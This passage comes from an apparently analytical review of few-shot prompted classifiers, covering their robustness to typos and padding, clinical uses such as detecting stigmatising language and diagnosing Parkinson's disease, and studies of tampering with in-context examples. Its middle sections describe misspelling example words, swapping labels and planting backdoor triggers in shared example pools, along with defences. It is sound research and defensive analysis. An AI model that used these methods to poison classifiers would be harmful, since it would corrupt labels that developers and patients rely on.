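| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 / 75.0 | 66.4 / 66.0 | 68.5 / 68.0 |
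| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 / 67.7 | 58.9 / 61.6 | 59.8 / 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 / 63.4 | 57.6 / 57.5 | 54.2 / 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 / 33.1 | 34.2 / 27.3 | 21.9 / 10.7 |

The largest loss occurred with examples in the prompt, when quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by 27.34 percentage points, more than a third of its original score. Without examples, the same model lost 16.47 points.

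Adding examples to the prompt reduced the accuracy lost to typing errors for four of the six models, but only Llama 3.3 70B became clearly more accurate on the misspelled questions. The two measures need separating because a smaller loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. With examples, Llama 3.1 8B's loss from typing errors fell from 9.3 to 5.9 points, but it answered fewer misspelled questions correctly because the examples had lowered its score on the original questions by 10 points.

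Some of these losses may come from answers the parser couldn't read. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% on padded questions with examples, though even a model that guessed among the four options should score about 25%. The parser accepted only a letter between two special tags. The examples followed each test set's own template, so they may have shown answers without these tags and led models to omit them. Romanou and colleagues don't report the number of examples, the share of unreadable answers, or whether they altered the examples along with the question. If they altered only the question, the model saw examples in a cleaner format than the question it had to answer.

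### Changes that average accuracy hides

Romanou and colleagues also measure how often a model is right on one version of a question and wrong on another. Let $q_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly. Their brittleness score for a single test set is

$$\Pi = \frac{\text{mean}\big(q_i(1-q_i)\big)}{\text{mean}\big(q_i(1-q_i)\big) + \text{var}(q_i)}$$

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the numerator, while one it gets right on half the versions adds the most. The score is therefore the share of the variation in correctness that occurs between versions of the same question rather than between easy and hard questions.

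Most of the open models scored about a half. For a model with an average accuracy of 65%, this score means that two versions picked at random give different results, one right and one wrong, on about 23% of questions, compared with about 5% for a model with an average accuracy of 95%. Llama 3.3 70B averaged close to 65% without examples, and no single alteration lowered its accuracy by more than 7.5 points, so many of its changes must have cancelled out. Each version was run only once, so the score also includes any variation that would have occurred with an unchanged prompt.

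The other two test sets require longer answers, and their results are weak evidence about classifiers. On HumanEval, where the model writes code, changes such as split words lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. A classifier that outputs a label from a fixed set can't fail in this way. On GSM8K's math problems, adding material such as a persona raised the same model's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%.

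### Claude Opus 4.5

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, only without examples. It answered 78.6% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly. Random runs of extra spaces lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, missing small words by 4.6 and typing errors by 4.3. Quotation marks lowered it by only 1.9 points, and padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised it. The model's losses from damaged words were only somewhat smaller than those of the open models, but padding affected it much less.

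Asking Claude to reason step by step made little difference to its robustness. When questions had typing errors, missing words or extra spaces, accuracy fell by 2.8 points without the request and 2.4 points with it. Accuracy on the original questions was above 92%, but this isn't comparable with the 78.6% because it pools all the questions, which gives large test sets more weight, and excludes questions where the parser could not extract an answer. If the alterations made some answers unreadable, excluding those questions would also hide part of the loss.

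GPT-4o gained over 4 points on ANLI from a similar request. The words in an ANLI pair are intact, and the hard part is working out what follows from them. Written reasoning can help with that. When a question is misspelled, the model must first recover the words before it can reason about them, and Romanou and colleagues found that the alterations also lowered the quality of Claude's written reasoning.

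## Classifiers whose examples have been tampered with

An attacker who alters the examples can affect the label of every later text, including texts the attacker has never seen, because the same examples often go into every prompt. Altering an input text usually affects only that text's label.

Many developers don't write all their own examples. They may take them from a pool of labelled texts to which many people contribute, or copy a prompt template that somebody else published. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) names shared templates as a point of exposure, along with agent systems, in which a language model carries out tasks using material that its users don't fully control. Anyone who contributes to the pool, publishes the template or can edit the file of examples could therefore change the labels a classifier assigns without touching the model or the incoming texts.

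### Small changes to the wording of examples

Wang and colleagues measured this risk in 2023 on GPT-2 and two models with 7 billion weights, LLaMA and Vicuna (a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations with ChatGPT). Their attacker could misspell or replace words in the example texts, but couldn't change the examples' labels or the text to be classified. Each altered example also had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a program that compares sentences. The attacker couldn't see the model's weights but could send the model prompts and read the label probabilities.

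In one case, LLaMA correctly labeled an encyclopedia entry about a footballer "athlete", with a probability of 89%. After a few changes to the examples in the prompt, such as misspelling "River" as "Rievr" in one about a Romanian river, it labeled the same entry "artist", with a probability of 48%. Annotators judged 88% to 96% of a sample of altered prompts to be coherent, grammatical and fluent, so a person skimming the examples could easily miss the changes.

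The table shows LLaMA's accuracy in percent before and after the attack, with the attack success rate in brackets. The task in TREC is to sort questions by type, and in RTE it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 71.0 → 28.8 (59%) | 78.4 → 6.8 (91%) | 77.8 → 1.8 (98%) |
| SST-2 | 69.0 → 40.0 (42%) | 81.8 → 45.8 (44%) | 92.2 → 40.2 (56%) |
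| TREC | 53.4 → 31.0 (42%) | 51.0 → 11.0 (78%) | 58.4 → 5.4 (91%) |
| RTE | 73.4 → 16.4 (78%) | 59.0 → 0.2 (100%) | 61.8 → 0.0 (100%) |

These figures are for a strong attacker, who knew each text and its correct label, altered the examples separately for each text, and stopped once the model misclassified it. Accuracy on the two-label tasks, SST-2 and RTE, could therefore fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

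### Whether more examples make a classifier less robust

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness decreases as the number of examples grows. The attack success rate rose with every increase in the number of examples, for all three models and all four datasets.

Part of this rise comes from how the rate is calculated. On SST-2, LLaMA's accuracy under attack was 40.0% with one example and 40.2% with eight. The success rate rose from 42% to 56% only because accuracy without an attack rose from 69.0% to 92.2%, so there were more correct answers for the attack to change. On the other three datasets, LLaMA's accuracy under attack fell sharply as examples were added, as did GPT-2's and Vicuna's on SST-2.

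More examples also gave the attacker more words to change. The similarity limit applied to each example separately, so an attacker could make roughly eight times as many changes with eight examples as with one. Wang and colleagues did not separate the two effects, which would require keeping the number of altered words constant while adding untouched examples.

A later experiment suggests that attacks succeed much less often when the attacker can change less of the text. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of attack on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, but let the attacker change at most 15% of the words and, on RTE, only the second sentence of each pair. With eight randomly chosen examples, the attack succeeded 14% of the time on RTE and 19% on TREC, compared with 100% and 91% for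 LLaMA. The tighter limits may not explain the whole difference, because Llama 2 was also more accurate before the attack.

Even with these limits, the average success rate over six datasets rose from about 18% with two examples to 24% with eight. But 15% of a longer prompt is more words, so this has the same problem as the original experiment. The detailed results also appear to contain a copying mistake, since they list the same accuracy under attack (59.21%) and standard deviation (8.90 points) for RTE and TREC with 16 random examples.

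Some of the classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked performed poorly even before the attack. LLaMA with eight examples scored 61.8% on RTE, not far above guessing. Such a classifier probably gives the two labels similar probabilities on many texts, so a slight change is enough to switch its prediction. Even without an attack, Vicuna's accuracy on DBPedia fell from 77.2% with one example to 41.4% with eight, which makes the 96% success rate against it hard to interpret.

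The success rate also depended on the template. When Wang and colleagues used a different template for SST-2, the success rate against LLaMA with one example was 81% instead of 42%. This 39-point difference is larger than the 14-point difference between one example and eight under the original template.

### Altered examples in front of new texts

An attacker who tampers with a shared set of examples usually doesn't know which texts will follow. Wang and colleagues tested this case by preparing altered examples against 15 texts and then placing them in front of other texts. LLaMA's average accuracy, before and after the tampering, was:

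| Dataset | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 63.2 → 17.1 | 75.8 → 16.9 | 78.6 → 21.7 |
| SST-2 | 66.6 → 56.3 | 82.6 → 55.5 | 93.7 → 55.3 |
| TREC | 55.4 → 43.4 | 52.3 → 31.0 | 59.4 → 29.7 |
| RTE | 66.7 → 53.3 | 65.3 → 56.3 | 63.9 → 57.7 |

For this test, Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the relative fall in accuracy, so any wrong answers that the tampering happens to correct reduce it. They highlight a rate of 72% for DBPedia with eight examples. The highest rate was 77%, with four examples, and the rates on RTE were only 10% to 20%. Examples altered to mislead the model on one text worked less well on others, lowering accuracy on DBPedia by 33% in relative terms with eight examples and slightly raising it on SST-2 with one.

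Under this more realistic threat, the results no longer show that more examples generally make a classifier less robust. Accuracy after tampering fell substantially with more examples only on TREC. It hardly changed on SST-2, and it was highest with eight examples on DBPedia and RTE. A developer who used eight examples instead of one for SST-2 would get about the same accuracy under attack, roughly 55%, but 94% instead of 67% without an attack.

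A zero-shot prompt has no examples to tamper with. Wang and colleagues did not test one, so their results can't show how accurate it would have to be before a developer worried about tampering should prefer it.

### Retrieving examples from a pool

A developer with a large pool of labelled texts can have a search program pick the examples most similar to each new text. An altered entry then appears in the prompt only for texts that resemble it, whereas in a fixed prompt it would appear for every text. But a person can check eight fixed examples in a few minutes and can't check thousands of entries that quickly. Choosing examples by similarity also lets a malicious contributor target particular texts by writing an entry that resembles them.

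Yu and colleagues compared random examples with examples chosen by three search programs. BM25 matches shared words, while SBERT and Instructor compare sentences by meaning. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 2 with eight examples, averaged over six datasets. The first row also averages over three attacks that misspell or replace words in the text to be classified.

| What the attacker changes | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
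|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text to be classified | 59.0 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.1 |
| Wording of the examples | 24.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| Labels of the examples | 88.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| Labels, keeping the number of each | 59.8 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Half the pool, replaced with unrelated text | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Yu and colleagues report that retrieval lowered the success rate of attacks on the text by 4.87%. The rate fell from 58.98% with random examples to 54.11% with examples retrieved by Instructor, a drop of 4.87 percentage points, or about 8% in relative terms.

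Examples similar to the input helped here, although He and colleagues found that they widened the gap between ordinary and adversarial sentence pairs. The two results are compatible, because a misspelled film review usually has the same correct label as the reviews it resembles, while an adversarial pair often has a different label from the pairs it resembles.

Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that retrieval raises the success rate of attacks on the examples by 2%, but give a range of 1% to 6% in the body of the paper, and they explain neither calculation. In their results, the change ranges from a fall of 6.8 percentage points to a rise of 7.4, depending on the attack and the retriever. Retrieval made the classifier more vulnerable to altered wording on all six datasets except SST-2. When the attacker swapped labels but kept the number of each, retrieval lowered the average success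 rate, mainly because of TREC, where the rate fell from 41% to between 3% and 10%. The other five datasets show no consistent benefit.

Swapping labels was by far the most effective attack. On SST-2 with random examples, it reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 7.1%. The random labels that Min and colleagues tested had done far less harm, but they were not chosen to cause errors on particular texts. For each text, Yu and colleagues' attacker tried swapping the examples' labels and kept the swaps that made the correct answer less probable.

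Swapping a label is also a different kind of change from misspelling a word, because the examples then demonstrate the wrong answer, and a classifier that learns from its examples ought to follow them. Yu and colleagues showed students 100 attacked RTE prompts, and the students got 63% right after label swaps and 81% after changes to the wording.

An attacker who alters wording needs access to the right model. Changes that misled the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work on other models, while most of the other attacks worked on models of similar size 15% to 40% of the time. Many commercial services also don't return the probabilities that guide such an attack. Someone who enters a wrong label in a shared pool of examples needs neither the model nor its probabilities. However, a few untargeted errors would do less damage than the table shows.

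### Adding altered texts to the pool

Yu and colleagues also tried using the pool as a defence:

1. The developer alters texts from the pool in the ways an attacker might, keeping their correct labels.
2. The developer adds the versions that mislead the model to the pool.
3. When an altered text arrives, the search program can return similarly altered examples with correct labels. Each prompt may contain only one version of any original.

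This method protects against changes to the text being classified. Yu and colleagues did not test it against tampered examples, and it does not remove bad entries from the pool.

They report that the defence reduced the attack success rate by 15%, which could refer to either of two comparisons on RTE, the only dataset they used. With BM25 as the search program, the defence lowered the average rate from 74.1% to 63.0%, a drop of 11 points, or 15% in relative terms. With SBERT and the defence, the rate was 58.5%, which is 15.6 points lower than with BM25 and no defence, but part of that difference may come from the change of search program.

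The defence looks better when each search program is compared with and without it. The attack success rate fell by 11 points for BM25 and Instructor and by 30 points for SBERT, from 88.2% to 58.5%. The SBERT version did slightly better than a model fine-tuned on altered texts (60.5%) and needed no training. Still, the best of the defended classifiers labelled only about 31% of attacked texts correctly, on a task where guessing gets about 50% right.

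The test used the same three attacks that had produced the extra examples, so the defence may work less well against kinds of alteration the developer didn't foresee. The description of the pool also contains an error, since Yu and colleagues report selecting 7,293 distinct training examples from RTE but elsewhere give the size of its training set as 2,489.

### Examples that plant a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples that link a word or phrase, called the trigger, to a label of the attacker's choice. The classifier still labels ordinary texts sensibly, but it tends to give the attacker's label to texts containing the trigger. An attacker may prefer this because the owner is less likely to look for a problem in a classifier that works normally most of the time. The owner's usual accuracy test would miss the backdoor because the test texts don't contain the trigger.

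Ren and colleagues tested this attack and a defence that adds clean examples to the prompt. Half of the added examples are the ones most similar to the existing examples, and half are the ones the model labels correctly with the highest confidence. The table shows results on SST-2, in percent, before and after the defence. The success rate is the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label when that label was wrong.

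| Model | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 66 billion weights | 100.0 → 76.4 | 87.6 → 68.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 93.3 → 33.1 | 92.6 → 93.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 47.6 → 17.2 | 94.7 → 94.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9 → 3.7 | 95.4 → 97.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.2 → 3.9 | 98.4 → 98.3 |

The attack hardly worked on the two commercial models. GPT-3.5 also mislabelled nearly 5% of ordinary texts, so ordinary error may account for much of its 6.9% attack success rate. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four OPT models, which range from 6.7 to 66 billion weights. Yu and colleagues found Llama 2 more robust at 70 billion weights than at 13 billion, but only by about 6 points on average.

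Ren and colleagues explain the defence with a simple model, in which the examples support two competing rules: the real task and the attacker's link between trigger and label. Simplified to treat all clean examples alike and all planted ones alike, their result is

$$P(\text{attacker's label}) \le \frac{1}{1 + R}, \qquad R \propto c^{\,n}\, p^{\,m}$$

Here $R$ measures how strongly the examples favour the real task over the attacker's rule. Each of the $n$ clean examples multiplies $R$ by a factor $c$ of at least 1, and each of the $m$ planted examples multiplies it by a factor $p$ below 1. If added examples raise $R$ from 1 to 4, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success falls from 50% to 20%. The derivation assumes that each rule determines the label with certainty, so it is more useful for explaining why clean examples help than for predicting how much they help.

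Clean examples therefore made these classifiers more robust, at least against this attack. This is further reason to doubt that the number of examples alone makes a classifier vulnerable, and to examine how many of them an attacker controls.

The defence can reduce accuracy. OPT lost 19 points on ordinary reviews, and an older open model with 20 billion weights lost 17 points on AG News. The defence also requires clean examples. A developer who can draw only from the tampered pool may add more planted examples by mistake, and choosing entries similar to the existing ones could make this more likely.

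### Newer models

No one appears to have published a study replicating Wang and colleagues' experiment with models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the tests above, GPT-4o, came out in 2024.

Related work provides only partial evidence. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) introduced another attack on the examples, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports lowers accuracy by up to 10% on models including GPT-4. That is far less than the near-total failures of LLaMA. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on the examples changed answers more often than attacks on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

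*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that larger models are more robust to such attacks. Its test on SST-2 varies the number of clean examples, but simulates the attack by shifting numbers inside the model instead of changing words. An attacker who can only edit text may not be able to produce those shifts, so the test can't replace an experiment that alters the examples themselves.

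In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) report that 67% of predicted labels changed when they altered the examples in prompts for classifying tweets about a respiratory virus as positive, negative or neutral. But accuracy was 33% before the change and 37% after it, close to chance for three labels, and two sets of random guesses would also disagree about 67% of the time. Jhuma and Faisal write that they used a placeholder function to simulate the model's predictions "for demonstration purposes". If the reported figures come from that function, they don't show how a language model responds to tampering.

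## Finding stigmatising language and other categories in health records

Clinicians write notes quickly, for colleagues who share their shorthand. An abbreviation can have several meanings ("MS" may be multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis), and much of the text is in fragments. In *Low-resource classification of mobility functioning information in clinical sentences*, Le, Duong and Thieu (2023) left out sentences longer than 45 tokens because many were incomplete and had been split in the wrong place.

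Notes also mention many symptoms that the patient does not have. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (2026) therefore labels each symptom as present, absent or not reported. It gives a sample prompt with one example, in which a patient coughs but has "no sign of elevated temperature" and the label is "No fever". The example shows the model how to label a negated symptom, but because it is the only one, it could also bias the model towards "No fever".

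Some categories are rare. Le and colleagues found few descriptions of mobility in public collections of notes, so they tested their classifiers on 500 sentences with such a description and 500 without. A score from this even mix is a poor guide to how many false alarms the classifiers would produce in ordinary notes.

Privacy rules and the need for expensive clinical expertise make labelled notes hard to obtain, according to *Section Classification on German Doctor's Letters using Few-shot Learning and Prompting*. Privacy rules also limit the choice of model, because using a commercial service usually means sending it the notes. *MedSlice* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 identified the sections of clinical notes better than open models, but adds that privacy concerns often restrict access to models like GPT-4.

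### Stigmatising language in discharge summaries

A doctor who writes "patient claims pain is 10/10" suggests that the patient may not be telling the truth. In *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) tested whether prompted classifiers can find such language. They cite research in which physicians who read stigmatising notes formed more negative attitudes to the patient and treated pain less aggressively.

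Chen and colleagues used 5,043 sentences from one hospital in Boston, each containing a word such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". A clinician and two research assistants had labelled 64.4% of the sentences stigmatising because they cast the patient's behaviour in a negative light. The data agreement did not allow cloud services, so Chen and colleagues tested five open models, the largest with 9 billion weights.

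They compared four prompts. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the sentence conveyed stigmatisation. In two others, they asked the model to reason first, either step by step or from clues such as tone. In the fourth, their own "guided" prompt, they described five characteristics of stigmatising language and named the word to be judged. The table gives F1 for the generic and guided prompts with 0, 4 and 16 examples per label, so the largest prompts contained 32 examples.

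| Model | Generic: 0 | 4 | 16 | Guided: 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.811 | 0.789 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.849 | 0.899 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 0.762 | 0.820 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.861 | 0.892 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.842 |

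Adding four examples per label made three of the five models worse with the generic prompt, but only Flan-T5 with the guided prompt. The guided prompt without examples averaged 0.838, higher than the generic prompt with 32 examples (0.813). Chen and colleagues did not test the descriptions and the named word separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

These scores are less impressive when compared with a program that answers "yes" to every sentence, which would have an F1 of 0.78. The generic prompt without examples averaged less than that, at 0.746. The abstract reports that the best zero-shot model beat an older method by 18.7%, but that method scored only 0.723.

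The published figures are also inconsistent with each other. For Llama 3 with the generic prompt and no examples, the reported precision (the share of flagged sentences that are stigmatising) and recall (the share of stigmatising sentences that are flagged) imply an accuracy of about 76% on this mix of sentences, but the reported accuracy is 70.9%. For the older method, precision and recall imply an accuracy of 64%, but the reported figure is 73.8%. Small differences between F1 scores in the table may therefore be unreliable.

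### Compared with fine-tuned models

RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 3,543 labelled sentences, reached an F1 of 0.931. Llama 3 came within 3.2% of this with far fewer labelled sentences, using 32 as examples in the prompt and another 30 that Chen and colleagues had used to adjust the prompt's wording.

The two models made different errors, however. Applied to 1,000 sentences with the same mix of labels, the reported precision and recall give roughly these counts:

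| Model | Stigmatising sentences missed | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56 | 31 |
| Llama 3, 32 examples | 37 | 96 |

Llama 3 would miss fewer stigmatising sentences but raise three times as many false alarms.

Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting offers a "robust and flexible solution". Elsewhere in the paper, "robust" describes an average over repeated runs or a strong benchmark. They did not test whether misspelling, rewording or otherwise altering a sentence changed its label, so the study does not measure robustness to perturbations. The closest evidence is a comparison of prompts, in which average zero-shot accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 80.7%. But those prompts gave the models different information, so the difference doesn't show how the models would respond to a harmless rewording.

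### Differences between patient groups

A classifier that misses more stigmatising language about one group of patients leaves more of it in their records. Chen and colleagues compared groups by true positive rate (recall), false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) and F1. They took the difference between men and women for sex, and the largest difference between any group and the median group for age and race. The table gives these differences in percentage points, averaged over the five models of each kind.

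| Measure | Fine-tuned: sex | Age | Race | 16 examples per label: sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 3.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| False positive rate | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| F1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The differences were similarly small with no examples, so adding examples had little effect on fairness here. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models do worse on groups that are rare in their training data, and that prompted models depend less on such data.

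The prompted models' racial differences in true positive rate are suspiciously small. The dataset has only 69 stigmatising sentences about Asian patients. If a classifier finds 87% of stigmatising sentences in every group, chance alone would typically move its rate for this group by about 4 points. Yet the largest difference between racial groups was 1.5 points across all five prompted models and every number of examples.

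The F1 scores give another reason for doubt, because F1 depends on how common the label is. Stigmatising language appeared in 71.5% of sentences about Black patients and 55.2% of those about Asian patients. If Llama 3's overall error rates under the guided prompt with no examples applied to both groups, F1 would be about 0.87 for Black patients and 0.81 for Asian patients. Yet Chen and colleagues report that no racial group's F1 differed from the median by more than 0.006. The differences in error rates they report are too small to explain this discrepancy, so the fairness results need checking before a hospital relies on them.

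A classifier can also have equal error rates across groups and still be inaccurate. If it flagged every sentence, for example, both error rates would be the same for every group. RoBERTa flagged about 9% of harmless sentences, and its false positive rate differed between groups by at most 2.8 points. Llama 3 with 32 examples flagged about 27% of harmless sentences, so patients in every group would probably have had fewer false alarms with RoBERTa.

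### Retrieving a similar example

Hospitals divide their notes into sections in different ways, so a fixed set of examples may look nothing like another hospital's notes. *Dynamic Few-Shot Prompting for Clinical Note Section Classification* (American Medical Informatics Association, 2025) describes a method that chooses new examples for each piece of text. The method was designed for small open models that a hospital can run itself.

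The same idea has helped in a related task, marking medical terms in a text. *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* (2026) argues that fixed examples often differ too much from the text being marked, which makes performance vary widely. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) summarises research on a task of this kind, where retrieving examples that shared words with the text consistently beat using a fixed set.

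Le and colleagues asked seven open models whether a sentence described a patient's mobility, giving them zero to eight examples chosen at random or retrieved by similarity to the sentence. Flan-T5 XXL, with 11 billion weights, gave the best result. Its F1 was 0.832 with either no examples or one random example, and 0.865 with one retrieved example. More retrieved examples lowered it slightly, to 0.848 with eight.

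Retrieved examples beat random ones in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and number of examples. But random examples are a weak baseline, since they scored below zero-shot prompting in 17 of the 28. Retrieved examples still scored below zero-shot prompting in 10.

The worst case was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, whose F1 fell from 0.655 to 0.088 when the prompt included one random example. Le and colleagues report that it answered "no" to most sentences, even though the example was always labelled "yes". They counted any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "no", so some of these answers may have been neither.

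Retrieving one example for each prompt also requires a pool of labelled sentences, and Le and colleagues used 250. When they fine-tuned Flan-T5 XXL on the same 250 sentences, training only a small set of added weights, F1 rose to 0.922. Fine-tuning on 50 sentences gave 0.871, about the same as retrieval. A hospital that already has a labelled pool may therefore get better results by fine-tuning a model on it, if it has the hardware.

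### Examples that harmed a medical model

Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will use examples well. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested Google's medical model MedGemma on 4,183 exam questions with four answer choices. Like MMLU, this tests question answering rather than classification of notes.

Adding three examples to the prompt lowered the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version from 47.6% to 35.7%. This is a fall of 11.9 percentage points, or a quarter of the original accuracy, though Sadanandan and Behzadan report it as 11.9%. The model chose "A" for 76.0% of questions, up from 45.9% without examples, although "A" was correct for only 32.2%. Unreadable replies made up less than 2.5% of replies in every condition, too few to explain the fall.

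They measure this preference as position bias:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \left| P_{\text{pred}}(i) - P_{\text{truth}}(i) \right|$$

$P_{\text{pred}}(i)$ is how often the model chooses letter $i$ and $P_{\text{truth}}(i)$ is how often that letter is correct. They report that examples raised the bias from 0.14 to 0.47. Applying the formula to their answer shares gives 0.07 and 0.22. The bias still roughly triples, but from a lower level.

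The choice of examples may have caused this result. If most of the three had "A" as their answer, or the last one did, the biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 could explain it. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't print the examples. They describe five other ways of choosing or ordering them, including one that balances the answer letters, but report no results for these.

Another of their headline results is doubtful. They report that rearranging the answer options changed the model's answer on 59.1% of questions on average, and that a random shuffle cut accuracy to 27.3%. But in a separate test on 1,000 questions, accuracy averaged 45.1% over four orders and varied little between them. They may have marked the shuffled answers against the original key, which would explain the discrepancy.

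Reading the probabilities of the four letters, without examples in the prompt, raised accuracy to 51.8% and nearly removed the position bias. A hospital that runs an open model itself can also use this method.

### Diagnosing Parkinson's disease from ten measurements

Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, gave language models structured data written out as text. Each prompt contained ten measurements, such as movement scores and brain-scan values, and the model had to classify the participant as healthy or as having Parkinson's disease.

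They tried zero to three pairs of examples, each with one patient and one healthy person. The data appeared as plain sentences or as a table and, for the Llama models, also with special markers. They chose the best combination for each model on 122 test participants, then used it on 31 people who joined the research project later. For comparison, they trained two conventional methods, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on the same measurements. The table gives macro-F1.

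| Model | Best format | Pairs of examples | 122 test participants | 31 later participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Markers | 2 | 0.987 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Table with markers | 3 | 0.987 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sentences or table | 2 | 0.987 | 0.936 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Table | 1 | 0.972 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4o | Sentences | 0 | 0.961 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Table | 2 | 0.910 | 0.836 |
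| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Sentences or table | 2 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 0.960 | 0.903 |
| Support vector machine | – | – | 0.960 | 0.484 |

No format or number of examples was best for every model. Shin and colleagues say that the markers strongly affected the Llama models' accuracy and stability, but their main results give only the best combination for each model, so they don't show how many diagnoses changed with each added pair. Choosing that combination using results from the test participants also favours the language models over logistic regression. The best language model made one error on the 122 participants and logistic regression made three, a difference small enough to come from this choice.

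When asked to add a three-sentence explanation after the diagnosis, GPT-4o diagnosed 30 of the 31 later participants correctly, up from 28, while Claude's correct diagnoses fell from 29 to 27. These results used the best settings for each task. The number of examples also differed, so the explanation may not be the only cause of the changes.

Once trained, the conventional methods always give the same diagnosis for the same measurements, but the language models sometimes did not. Over 30 identical runs, GPT-4o classified one healthy test participant as healthy 17 times and as having Parkinson's 13 times. Shin and colleagues examined four participants with inconsistent diagnoses and found no borderline measurements, so the inconsistency probably came from the models.

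The support vector machine gave the same answer every time but was not reliable on new people. Its reported accuracy and precision on the later group are consistent with it diagnosing all 31 people with Parkinson's, although only 15 had it. This can happen if new measurements are not scaled the same way as the training data, so a processing error is possible. Logistic regression misdiagnosed three people, all of them healthy.

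### What these evaluations leave out

Few evaluations redraw the examples often enough to show how much results depend on which ones are chosen. *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (2026) compares prompts with one to five examples on aged-care notes, but it uses the same hand-picked examples throughout. Chen and colleagues drew five random sets but report the average. A hospital would use one set, and the average doesn't show how poorly a classifier could perform with an unlucky one.

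Testing on another hospital's notes is also rare. All the stigmatising sentences came from one hospital, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to others. The Parkinson's study came closer by testing on later participants, but there were only 31 of them and they came from the same research project.

The usual scores also don't reflect how harmful each kind of error is. In the comparison above, Llama 3 missed 19 fewer stigmatising sentences than RoBERTa but raised 65 more false alarms, so it would be the better choice only if a missed sentence did more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues say they could not adjust the balance between these errors because prompted models don't output probabilities. But open models compute a probability for each label word, so a hospital could move the cut-off, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-3.

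False alarms matter more when the label is rare. If only 20% of the sentences were stigmatising and the error rates stayed the same, about 47% of the sentences Llama 3 flagged would be stigmatising, compared with 72% for RoBERTa.

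## Health text with typing errors, rewording and false claims

People who write health text make typing errors, mishear dictated words and leave things out. A classifier should cope with this, but in clinical text a tiny edit can also change which label is correct. Here are four invented cases:

| Question | Original | Edited | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the patient have a fever? | Afebrile overnight. | Febrile overnight. | no → yes |
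| Is this a usual dose? | Levothyroxine 50 mcg daily. | Levothyroxine 50 mg daily. | yes → no |
| Which body system is affected? | Mass in the ileum. | Mass in the ilium. | digestive → skeletal |
| Does the note mention arthritis? | Oxygen saturation 97% on RA. | Oxygen saturation 97% on rheumatoid arthritis. | no → yes |

The first two edits each delete one letter, and the second makes the dose a thousand times larger. The third replaces the word for part of the small intestine with a word that sounds the same but means part of the hip bone. In the fourth, a program wrongly expanded an abbreviation that the clinician had used to mean "room air".

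If altering a text changes its correct label but a robustness test keeps the old one, a correct answer counts as an error. If this happened with 5% of the altered texts, a perfect classifier would appear to lose 5 points of accuracy.

### Typing errors, homophones and missing words

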